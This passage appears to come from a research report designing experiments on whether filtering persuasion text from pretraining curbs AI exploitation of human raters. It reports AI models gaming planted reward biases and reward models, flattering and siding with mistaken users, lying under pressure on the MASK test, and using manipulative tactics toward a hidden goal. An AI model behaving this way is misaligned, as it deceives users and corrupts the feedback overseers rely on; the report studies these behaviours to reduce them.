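This gives 6.5 units of training for a feature that starts at 20% and 57 for one that starts at 2%. A filter that made flattery ten times rarer would make it take almost nine times as long to develop, even if the model learned just as much from each flattering answer. Other training algorithms will give other ratios, but researchers should always report the starting rates alongside the delays.

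Each training run should plant only one bias. If a run plants several, a filtered model can earn the bonus by adding chocolate to recipes and may never flatter the rater, much as the coding models exploited whichever loopholes remained. The reward that Marks and colleagues used would make this worse, because it gave more weight to the first bias in an answer than to later ones. Each model should also have a run with no bonus, to show which features become more common only because they accompany good answers.

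The test takes many runs, because chance affects when a model discovers an exploit. Suppose the natural logarithm of the number of steps to discovery varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a guess. Detecting a filter that doubles the number of steps for the persuasion family and doesn't change it for the arbitrary family, with 80% power, would take about 11 runs for each combination of model and family, or 44 in all. The failed replication of Wen and colleagues' study used 576 processor-hours per run. At that rate, the 44 runs would take about 25,000 processor-hours, a little more than one large pretraining run. Unlike a human study, the test needs people only to check a sample of the automatic counts.

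### What the results would mean

Suppose the unfiltered model takes 60 steps to exploit either family of biases, while the filtered model takes 180 for persuasion and 72 for the arbitrary biases. Filtering has slowed exploitation by a factor of 3 for persuasion and 1.2 for the arbitrary biases, so the slowdown specific to persuasion is 3/1.2 = 2.5.

| Persuasion biases | Arbitrary biases | Likely explanation |
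|---|---|---|
| Slower | Unchanged | The filter removed something that helps with persuasion in particular |
| Slower | Equally slower | The filtered model learns more slowly from any feedback |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Trial and error is enough, or the filter missed too much text |
| Unchanged | Slower | Chance, or the filter removed text that the arbitrary biases depend on, such as recipes |

If exploitation slows for neither family, the next step is to test what the filtered model knows about persuasion. If it can still explain flattery and false authority, the filter removed too little and the hypothesis remains untested. If it knows little about them and exploits them just as fast, the hypothesis is wrong for these biases.

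The three persuasion biases may well give different results, so an average could mislead. For example, a filter might delay citations of invented experts but not compliments. The final rates also matter, because if the filtered model reaches 50% later but ends as high as the unfiltered one, the filter has only delayed the behavior.

Researchers could also reward compliments and false authority, then check whether unwarranted certainty, a held-out bias, becomes more common too. Text about persuasion presents all three as ways to win people over, so rewarding two might increase the third, more so in the unfiltered model than in the filtered one. Hardly any text connects chocolate with decimals, so rewarding one should not increase the other in either model. A larger increase in unwarranted certainty in the unfiltered model would suggest that the filter had removed a general idea of what sways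 raters, which matters more than a delay in learning one trick.

### Where planted biases fall short

A planted bias is usually cruder than a human one. A program that rewards any compliment will reward "Great question!" every time, whereas a person tires of it, notices when it is insincere and may start to distrust the rest of the answer. The filtered model can probably still learn crude flattery, so the test may miss a real benefit if filtering prevents only the subtle flattery that works on attentive people. Simulated raters could respond more realistically, as the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' study did, but the errors would then be harder to count.

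Counting is also less reliable for some biases than for others. A program can find chocolate by searching for the word, but a person or another language model has to judge whether an answer is too confident. If that judge overlooks the filtered model's clumsier attempts, the filter will seem to work better than it does. Sheshadri and colleagues used one set of instructions to decide whether a bias could have come up and another to decide whether it did, and they suspect the first set was less accurate. People should check samples from both models and both families.

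The quality score *q* can also have exploits that nobody planted. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that a leading reward model scored above GPT-5's answers in at least 97.6% of cases. Random text scored badly, so the high scores came from specific weaknesses in the reward model. A persuasion filter would not prevent this kind of exploit, though no rater would approve the text. The researchers deliberately let the search leave ordinary language and removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A filtering study should keep that penalty and discard runs in which the reward rises because the answers have stopped making sense.

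## What do sycophancy tests measure?

Sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answers to suit what people seem to want to hear. They are easy to obtain and run, so a filtering study would probably include some. But they cover several behaviours, some of which require almost no persuasion knowledge. A filter could therefore work without changing a sycophancy score, or lower the score only by making the model sound less warm.

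### Three kinds of test

Some tests measure whether a model changes its answers to factual questions to agree with a user. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a user asks a multiple-choice question, gets an answer and objects, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The score is how often the model then abandons its answer, averaged over 11 objections of varying force. In a gentler version, the user suggests a wrong answer in the original question.

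Other tests measure whether a model echoes a user's opinions. The user briefly describes themselves and asks the model to choose between two positions. An invented item might read: "I'm a retired nurse and I've campaigned for higher taxes all my life. Should the government be larger or smaller?" The score is the share of answers that match the user's view.

A third group of tests concerns the user's conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used questions from people asking whether something they had done was all right. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one from a visitor who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o commended the visitor's intention to clean up. In a related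 test, the model comments on a poem or an argument, with and without a remark such as "I wrote this".

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that most sycophancy tests involve no people, although sycophancy implies an attempt to win human approval. These tests measure how often a model agrees, but not whether agreeing wins that approval.

### Scoring and fair baselines

A sycophancy test that uses factual questions should count only those the model first answered correctly, because changing a wrong answer after an objection may be sensible. Models also sometimes change their answers when no one has objected. If a model changes 10% of its correct answers when someone politely asks it to answer again, and 30% when someone objects, the objection accounts for only 20 of the 30 percentage points. A comparison of a filtered and an unfiltered model should use only questions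 that both first answered correctly, since otherwise a difference in knowledge could look like a difference in sycophancy.

On an opinion test with two options, whether a score of 50% is neutral depends on the users' views. If 70% of users favour larger government, a model that always gives that answer scores 70%, even though its answers don't depend on the user. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends repeating each question with the opposite user position and controlling for the order of the answers. The model with the fixed opinion would then score 50%.

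Questions about conduct usually have no agreed answer, so Cheng and colleagues compared models with people. Their score is the number of replies that explicitly approve of the user's action, divided by the number that explicitly approve or disapprove. This leaves out most replies. For the median model, only 885 of 3,027 general advice questions counted. A model that approves 200 times and disapproves 200 times scores 50%. If it then left out the explicit disapproval in 100 of those replies, its score would rise to 67% with no additional approvals. Cheng and colleagues found that models still approved more than people did when replies were counted in other ways, but a filter's effect might be much smaller than the gap between models and people.

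The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Selecting posts this way sets the human approval rate at 0%, and even an impartial model would sometimes disagree with the community. A better control is to present the same quarrel from each person's side and count how often the model clears both people. This tests whether the verdict depends on who is asking, though a model that is lenient with everyone will also score high.

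### How feedback training amplifies agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants. It also found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. This finding made RLHF the main suspected cause, but it didn't show when training on such preferences would make a model more sycophantic.

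Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition under which RLHF increases agreement with a user's false belief. It uses the factor *k* from their formula for how RLHF changes the share of answers with a bad feature. Here, *k* is the average of e^(β·reward) over agreeing answers divided by the average over correcting ones. At the optimum of RLHF, agreement has risen if and only if *k* > 1. Under weak optimization pressure, this means that agreeing answers get a higher average reward, but under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough.

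The reward difference depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so agreement can be preferred in most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are clumsy and raters prefer agreement to each of them 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that raters prefer it to agreement 99% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, but a reward model that can represent their preferences exactly will score corrections higher on average. Good corrections can therefore protect against sycophancy, and a filter that removed tactful writing might make them rarer.

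Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions with mistaken users. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A filtering study could use this reward comparison to choose its questions, because an average over all of them would combine increases and decreases.

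In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest without any suggestion from the user, then added a user suggestion of either a wrong answer or the right one.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
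|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

Readers need both columns to interpret the result. The AllenAI model strongly favours whatever the user says. DeBERTa agrees with wrong users slightly more often, but it is no more likely to agree with right ones, so the suggestion seems mainly to make it less accurate rather than pull it towards the user's answer. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the models' internal activity. This had worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for long answers, but here it could not reduce harmful agreement without side effects, such as reducing helpful agreement.

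Sycophancy also has sources other than human preferences. Yang and colleagues found that most of it was already present before preference training. In one of their models, the largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. To look for the source in the training data, they identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly different texts activated it. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from supervised fine-tuning.

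This is discouraging for a pretraining filter, but not decisive. Pretraining documents differ from chat in format as well as content, which could account for part of the gap. The direction also came from multiple-choice opinion questions, so it may not capture flattery or invented evidence.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, though many readers will take it as a relative increase. On the general advice questions, people approved 39% of the time, and the paper labels each model's bar with its difference from that rate, 48% on average. If these labels are percentage points, as The Decoder reads them, the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. A relative increase of 48% would put them at 58%.

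The overall figure of 49% also seems to be a difference in percentage points, though the paper doesn't state the unit. According to Stanford (2026), it covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts together. On the Reddit posts, models approved 51% of the time and people 0%, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. The gaps of 48 points on the advice questions and 51 on the Reddit posts average 49.5. The models are now old, since the researchers tested them between March and August 2025.

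Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply, and others discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies felt 25–62% more in the right than those who got the opposite, and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality.

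These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, the non-sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral chatbot in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family by only 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

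*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who decided alone. About 1,500 people each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who had talked to it than among those who had decided alone. Of 249 experts asked beforehand, 82% had predicted that talking to the chatbot would widen the gap.

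This is probably because the advice was informative as well as flattering. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it still left them no further apart than having no chatbot. The two studies are therefore compatible. In both, more sycophancy moved people towards what they already thought, but Conlon and Schwardmann could also measure the benefit of the advice. They studied mostly small decisions about money, where people probably had less pride at stake than in their own quarrels.

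The studies also suggest that flattery earns approval only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy with one version each. People rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the two versions told to be sycophantic did no better than the model without special instructions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. A model's sycophancy score could therefore keep rising after extra flattery stopped winning approval, and the score would then no longer measure rater exploitation.

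### What a filter could change

Agreeing with a user takes very little skill, and on many tests a model can do it by giving a single letter. Resisting pressure on facts probably depends more on how well the model has learned those facts than on persuasion knowledge. A filtered model that scores the same as an unfiltered one on these tests may still have lost techniques the tests don't require, such as citing a false authority or choosing evidence selectively.

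A lower score is also ambiguous. A filter that removed much advertising and self-help writing might leave the model with a drier style, and a judge scoring emotional validation would then find less of it. That change might not help anyone. When Cheng and colleagues gave participants either a warm, human-sounding reply or a machine-like one with the same content, the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. To separate tone from substance, researchers could have another model rewrite all the answers in one plain style before scoring them. If the filtered and unfiltered models then scored the same, the original difference was probably one of tone.

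The filtered model might also be worse at working out what the user thinks. On an opinion test, this would move its score towards 50%, which would look like independence. Asking the model to state the user's view would show whether it had this problem.

### The most informative tests

Comparing Naveed and Fain's four versions of one model shows which tests can detect differences in sycophancy. All four scored 53–54% on ordinary knowledge questions, so the instructions changed the model's behaviour without changing its knowledge.

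| Measure | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Clears both sides of a quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Validates the user's feelings or actions | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Comments are kinder if the user likes the work | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

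The last two measures have little room to rise in a model that is already agreeable. If feedback training made such a model more sycophantic, these scores could fail to show the change or any effect of the filter on it. The first two measures separate all four versions, and tone hardly affects them. In the quarrel test, for example, the model gives only a verdict. But the first two also require little persuasion knowledge, so they are most useful as controls. If a filter greatly changed their scores, it would probably have done something broader than remove persuasion techniques.

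Comments on a user's work are closer to what the filter is meant to affect, because the model has to find something to praise and make the praise believable. The usual score records only which of two comments is kinder, so it quickly reaches its maximum. Researchers could instead ask the model to rate the work out of ten and measure how much the rating rises when the user claims to be the author.

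The most informative test would have the model answer a user who holds a false belief, then show its answer to raters who don't know the truth. Researchers would separately record how often the model agrees with the user and how often raters approve of those agreeing answers. Warning the raters about flattery may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found, in an experiment with 2,800 people, that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.

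Suppose that after RLHF both models agree with 60% of false beliefs, but raters approve 50% of the unfiltered model's wrong answers and 35% of the filtered model's. A standard sycophancy test would show no difference between the models. Yet raters would approve wrong answers from the unfiltered model on 30% of the questions, and from the filtered model on 21%.

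## What do persuasion and deception tests add?

Sycophancy tests measure how often a model goes along with people, but not how good it is at changing their minds. In persuasion tests, researchers measure that skill directly by telling a model to argue for a position and recording how far people move towards it. Other tests measure tendencies, such as whether a model uses manipulative tactics when nobody has asked for them, or says things it doesn't believe. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) attributes deception to a combination of incentive, capability and trigger. In those terms, feedback from raters supplies the incentive, and a persuasion filter is meant to remove the capability. Only a test of persuasion on request can show directly whether the filter has removed it.

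### Changing minds on request

The largest of these experiments is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, which was 9.4 points in the average condition.

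Training after pretraining mattered more than model size. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The other method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, it picked the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 and made an 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

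This result is discouraging for the filtering hypothesis. Selecting for people's reactions increased persuasion using replies the model could already write, whereas further training on persuasive text added almost nothing. However, these models had already been trained on a great deal of persuasive text, so we can't tell from this experiment how a model trained on very little would perform. The result also conflicts with *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, in which fine-tuning on persuasive text did make a model of the same size more persuasive.

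### Facts or psychological tactics

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight sets of instructions. The most effective, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two psychological methods, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing is a campaigning method based on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points.

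Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, but AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

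The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

If models persuade mainly by giving people a lot of information, a persuasion filter has much less to remove. That information comes from text about economics, history and current affairs, which the filter would leave in. A filtered model might therefore do as well as an unfiltered one on a political persuasion test, even if it had never been trained on a manual on manipulation.

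A model could also exploit a hurried rater by making many plausible claims, some of them false, much as the reading model of Wen and colleagues did with invented statistics. In the 2026 study, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05.

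But it isn't settled that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to use information on newer models, in two experiments with 19,145 people. GPT-5 raised support for its side by 11 percentage points with that instruction, compared with 20 points with a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but by less than the margin of error.

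Chen, Kalla and Le also had a language model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers had no association with persuasion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest positive association. This may partly be because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees.

The length experiment also leaves some doubt, because a limit of about 50 words leaves less room for rapport as well as for facts. Under the limit, people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Facts probably account for much of the persuasion in political argument, but tactics may matter more in tasks where there are few facts to offer.

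### From the laboratory to raters

In its last experiment, the 2026 study tested behaviour as well as opinions. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

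In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an October review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may reveal little about ordinary donations. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, including building relationships and influencing the public. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to an overall impression that AI persuasion seems to have achieved little outside the laboratory.

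For a filtering study, the laboratory results are probably the better guide, because a rater is much like a participant in these experiments, a paid stranger who reads text for a few minutes and then gives a verdict. The effects fade, but that matters little here because a rater's approval enters the training data straight away. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

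### Manipulation without instructions

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the Google DeepMind tests of Gemini 3 Pro that King's article summarised. Participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. Gemini was instructed to use manipulative tactics in one version of the test, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other.

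Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version without them.

The extra manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On policy, both versions persuaded people more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing opinions but not at reversing them. In the supplement task, it was better at reversing them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and disparaging other people was correlated with more. The researchers did not randomise individual tactics, so these correlations don't show what each tactic caused.

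A filter could therefore reduce the number of manipulative phrases without making a model less persuasive. It could also make the model less persuasive without reducing the number of those phrases, if the model keeps trying the same tactics but carries them out badly.

Gemini had a hidden goal even in the version that gave the 8.8%, so that figure is also not quite a rate of unprompted manipulation. During ordinary feedback training, nobody gives the model a side to argue. A filtering study should add conversations in which users just ask for advice, and count the tactics before and after training. Any increase would come from the feedback rather than an instruction to persuade.

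Other developers have mostly tested models' ability to persuade. Linch describes an OpenAI test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human-written arguments. Anthropic's 2024 test found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as human writers.

Researchers in Zurich later posted GPT-4o's arguments on the forum itself without telling its users, and the accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing minds. Some accounts claimed false identities, such as trauma counsellor. Linch treats the gap between the two results as evidence that laboratory tests understate what models can do. This is plausible, but raters' opinions of an argument and actual changes of mind are different measures, which may explain part of the gap.

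### Saying what a model does not believe

A model that gives a wrong answer may be lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers when it has no reason to lie. In an invented example, the system prompt makes the model a spokesperson for a tobacco company, and a reporter asks whether smoking causes lung cancer. The test also poses the same question three times in separate, neutral conversations. For yes-or-no questions, it adds two indirect questions to check that the model's belief is stable. If the model consistently answers "yes" without the pressure but answers "no" to the reporter, the test counts the "no" as a lie.

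MASK has about 1,500 such items. In early 2025, the lying rates of ten leading models ranged from 27% to 63%. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but not more honest. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still helps separate lies from errors.

Its honesty score could mislead a filtering study because it is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and items on which the model has no stable belief count in the model's favour. Suppose an unfiltered model has a belief on 900 of 1,000 items and lies on 400 of them, for an honesty score of 60%. If a filtered model has a belief on only 700 items and lies equally often when it has one, it will tell 311 lies and score 69%, appearing more honest only because it has beliefs on fewer items. Researchers should compare the models on items where both have a stable belief, and report evasions separately.

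MASK may also count some answers as lies when they aren't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model may treat an instruction to be someone's spokesperson as a role to play, with no intent to deceive. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so its answer may be sincere. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by leaving out obvious fiction and prompts that claim to present new evidence, but neither problem is easy to rule out.

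Honesty scores can also change a lot while a model's knowledge stays the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it answered and raised its MASK honesty score from 54% to as much as 81%. So a higher honesty score for a filtered model would not show that it had lost any ability.

Honesty under pressure also doesn't reliably predict skill at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK honesty scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model. With only 12 models, this is weak evidence, but it fits the Gemini result.

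### Instructed and uninstructed deception

Most of these tests tell the model to persuade or put it under pressure to lie, whereas raters don't instruct it to do either. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* tested whether removing instructed deception also removes uninstructed deception. For each of two 32-billion-parameter models, the researchers collected questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly when a system prompt told it to please a mistaken user. They then trained the model to give its neutral answer despite the prompt. Other training examples came from MASK.

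For the uninstructed test, they deleted the system prompt and left only the user's mistaken claim.

| Share of questions on which the model deceived the user | QwQ, before → after | R1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction or similar pressure | 66.6% → 0.7% | 50.4% → 2.5% |
| Without an instruction | 8.8% → 0.0% | 16.9% → 3.9% |

The improvement carried over, which suggests that the two behaviours have something in common and that tests with instructions can be informative about behaviour without them. The models showed less uninstructed deception to begin with, though, especially QwQ. As a side effect, the models became much more likely to ignore legitimate context. Each kept only 2 of the 30 secrets it had been asked to keep, compared with 27 and 28 before. A revised method largely fixed this, but the researchers did not repeat the uninstructed test with it.

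The training had removed the models' tendency to deceive but not their ability to do so. After ten more training steps on examples of deception, an automatic check flagged 65% of QwQ's answers and 83% of R1's. A persuasion filter would have an advantage over this method only if what it removed took longer to relearn.

### Persuasion as a manipulation check

In experimental psychology, a manipulation check tests whether an intervention (the "manipulation") changed what it was supposed to change. For a persuasion filter, the obvious check is to ask the filtered and unfiltered models to persuade people before either has had feedback training. As with the planted biases, a later finding of no difference in rater exploitation counts against the hypothesis only if the filtered model was clearly worse at persuading people in this check.

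A useful test would give the filtered model and the control model the same passage and the same wrong answer to defend, then count how many raters accept it. This would be a better check than a general political test, on which a model can do well with facts alone. Researchers could supply a fixed list of facts and limit the length of replies, so that neither model wins by writing more. They could also ask for particular techniques, such as flattery or false authority. If the filtered model were worse at these but equally good at presenting evidence, the filter would have worked roughly as intended. If it were worse at everything, it would probably have lost general ability. Comparing it with the control model, which has an equal amount of harmless text removed from its training data, would help to show this.

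The check is worth repeating after feedback training. If a filtered model starts out less persuasive and then catches up, it has relearned the skill from the feedback.

The check is affordable if the unfiltered model is reasonably persuasive. Suppose it moves people by 6 points on a 100-point scale and the filter halves this. Suppose also that final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for people's initial ratings, which is roughly what the margins of error in the 2026 study of debaters imply. Detecting the 3-point difference with 80% power takes

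2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 3² ≈ 700

conversations with each model. If the two models then came out exactly equal, the margin of error would be about 2 points, so the filter could still have removed up to a third of the ability. Researchers who want to conclude that a filter failed need a larger sample than those who only want to detect a big success.

The check also needs an unfiltered model that can persuade people, which a small training run may not produce. The 8-billion-parameter model in the *Science* study was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 28 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for their models.

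Refusals can make a model look less persuasive than it is. If two models each move people by 6 points when they cooperate, but one refuses a quarter of the requests, its average falls to 4.5. Chen, Kalla and Le saw only one refusal in their two experiments, but models may refuse requests to flatter or mislead someone more often than requests to argue about the minimum wage. A model can also comply but make a weaker attempt. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training made it less engaging on health, where it was least persuasive. The results should include refusal rates, and the main comparison should use topics that neither model refuses.

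A badly chosen prompt can hide ability too. GPT-5's effect nearly doubled when Chen, Kalla and Le replaced the information instruction with a plain one, a bigger change than many filters would be expected to produce. A pilot study should therefore try several prompts on each model, and the main test should use each model's best prompt with new participants. Picking the best of several replies, as in the *Science* study, would bring out even more ability. Including examples of good persuasion in the prompt is riskier, because they may teach the filtered model what the filter removed.

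AI judges are a cheap substitute for human raters, but their errors tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose 10% of the unfiltered model's replies and 5% of the filtered model's are manipulative, and the judge flags 80% of manipulative replies but also 5% of harmless ones. The measured rates will be 12.5% and 8.75%, so a filter that halved manipulation will appear to have cut it by less than a third. The errors can also make the filter look more effective than it is, if the judge detects polished manipulation but misses the clumsier attempts that a filtered model may make.

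Simulated users add errors of their own. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often. They checked their judge against 5,401 human annotations, but only for policy conversations, so they did not use it for the other topics. A filtering study would need a similar check on replies from both models, because a judge may be accurate on one model's style but not the other's.

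## How can one tell how much persuasion text the filter missed?

If a filtered model persuades people as well as an unfiltered one, the filter may have missed too much persuasion text, or the model may never have needed that text. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to know the filter's recall, the share of all persuasion text that it removed. Its precision, the share of the removed text that was persuasion text, is easier to measure because researchers can read a sample of what it removed. To measure recall, they have to agree on what counts as persuasion text and search for the small number of missed documents among the tens of millions that the filter kept.

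### What counts as persuasion text

A filter aimed only at descriptions of persuasion, such as sales manuals and psychology papers, would leave most examples of it in place, including advertisements, reviews, political arguments and novels whose characters persuade one another. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a web corpus that an automatic classifier had sorted by type of text. The English part contained about 421 billion tokens of advertising and other commercial text and 416 billion of opinion, together 29% of the tokens in the nine main types.

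There is some evidence that examples of persuasion matter. In *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuning a model on factual arguments, which were examples of persuasion rather than lessons in it, raised the model's rate of attempted persuasion from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion. Many people would want a filter to keep such arguments, so it makes sense to label rational persuasion separately rather than assume it is irrelevant.

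*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) uses a similar distinction for harmful content. It labels text as topical if it discusses a harm and toxic if it has harmful intent, and estimates that 3.4–10.6% of the text in web corpora is topical and 2.1–4.1% is toxic. It aims to remove only the toxic text, but a persuasion filter may have to remove both kinds, because a manual can teach a technique that an advertisement only demonstrates.

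A scheme for persuasion could classify each passage by whether it describes, practises or depicts persuasion, and by whether the persuasion relies on evidence or on a human weakness.

| Passage | Role | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A psychology paper on why people obey authority | Describes | Weakness |
| A guide to spotting fraudulent emails that quotes three of them | Describes, as a warning | Weakness |
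| "Only two left! Nine out of ten doctors recommend it." | Practises | Weakness |
| A newspaper column that defends a tax with accurate figures | Practises | Evidence |
| A forum reply that praises the questioner's intelligence, then gives good advice | Practises | Both |
| A novel in which a courtier flatters a king into giving him a castle | Depicts | Weakness |
| A shop page that lists a jacket's size, price and material | None | – |

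Labels based on genre would classify the shop page differently. *ChatGPT* (2023), a study of automatic genre labelling, counts online shops as text meant to sell and product specifications as information, even though the wording may be the same.

Labellers can identify a passage's purpose and technique from the text more easily than they can agree on how persuasive it is, because a message's effect varies from person to person. When people in *PVP* (2025) rated the persuasiveness of images from 0 to 10, they agreed no more than chance would predict.

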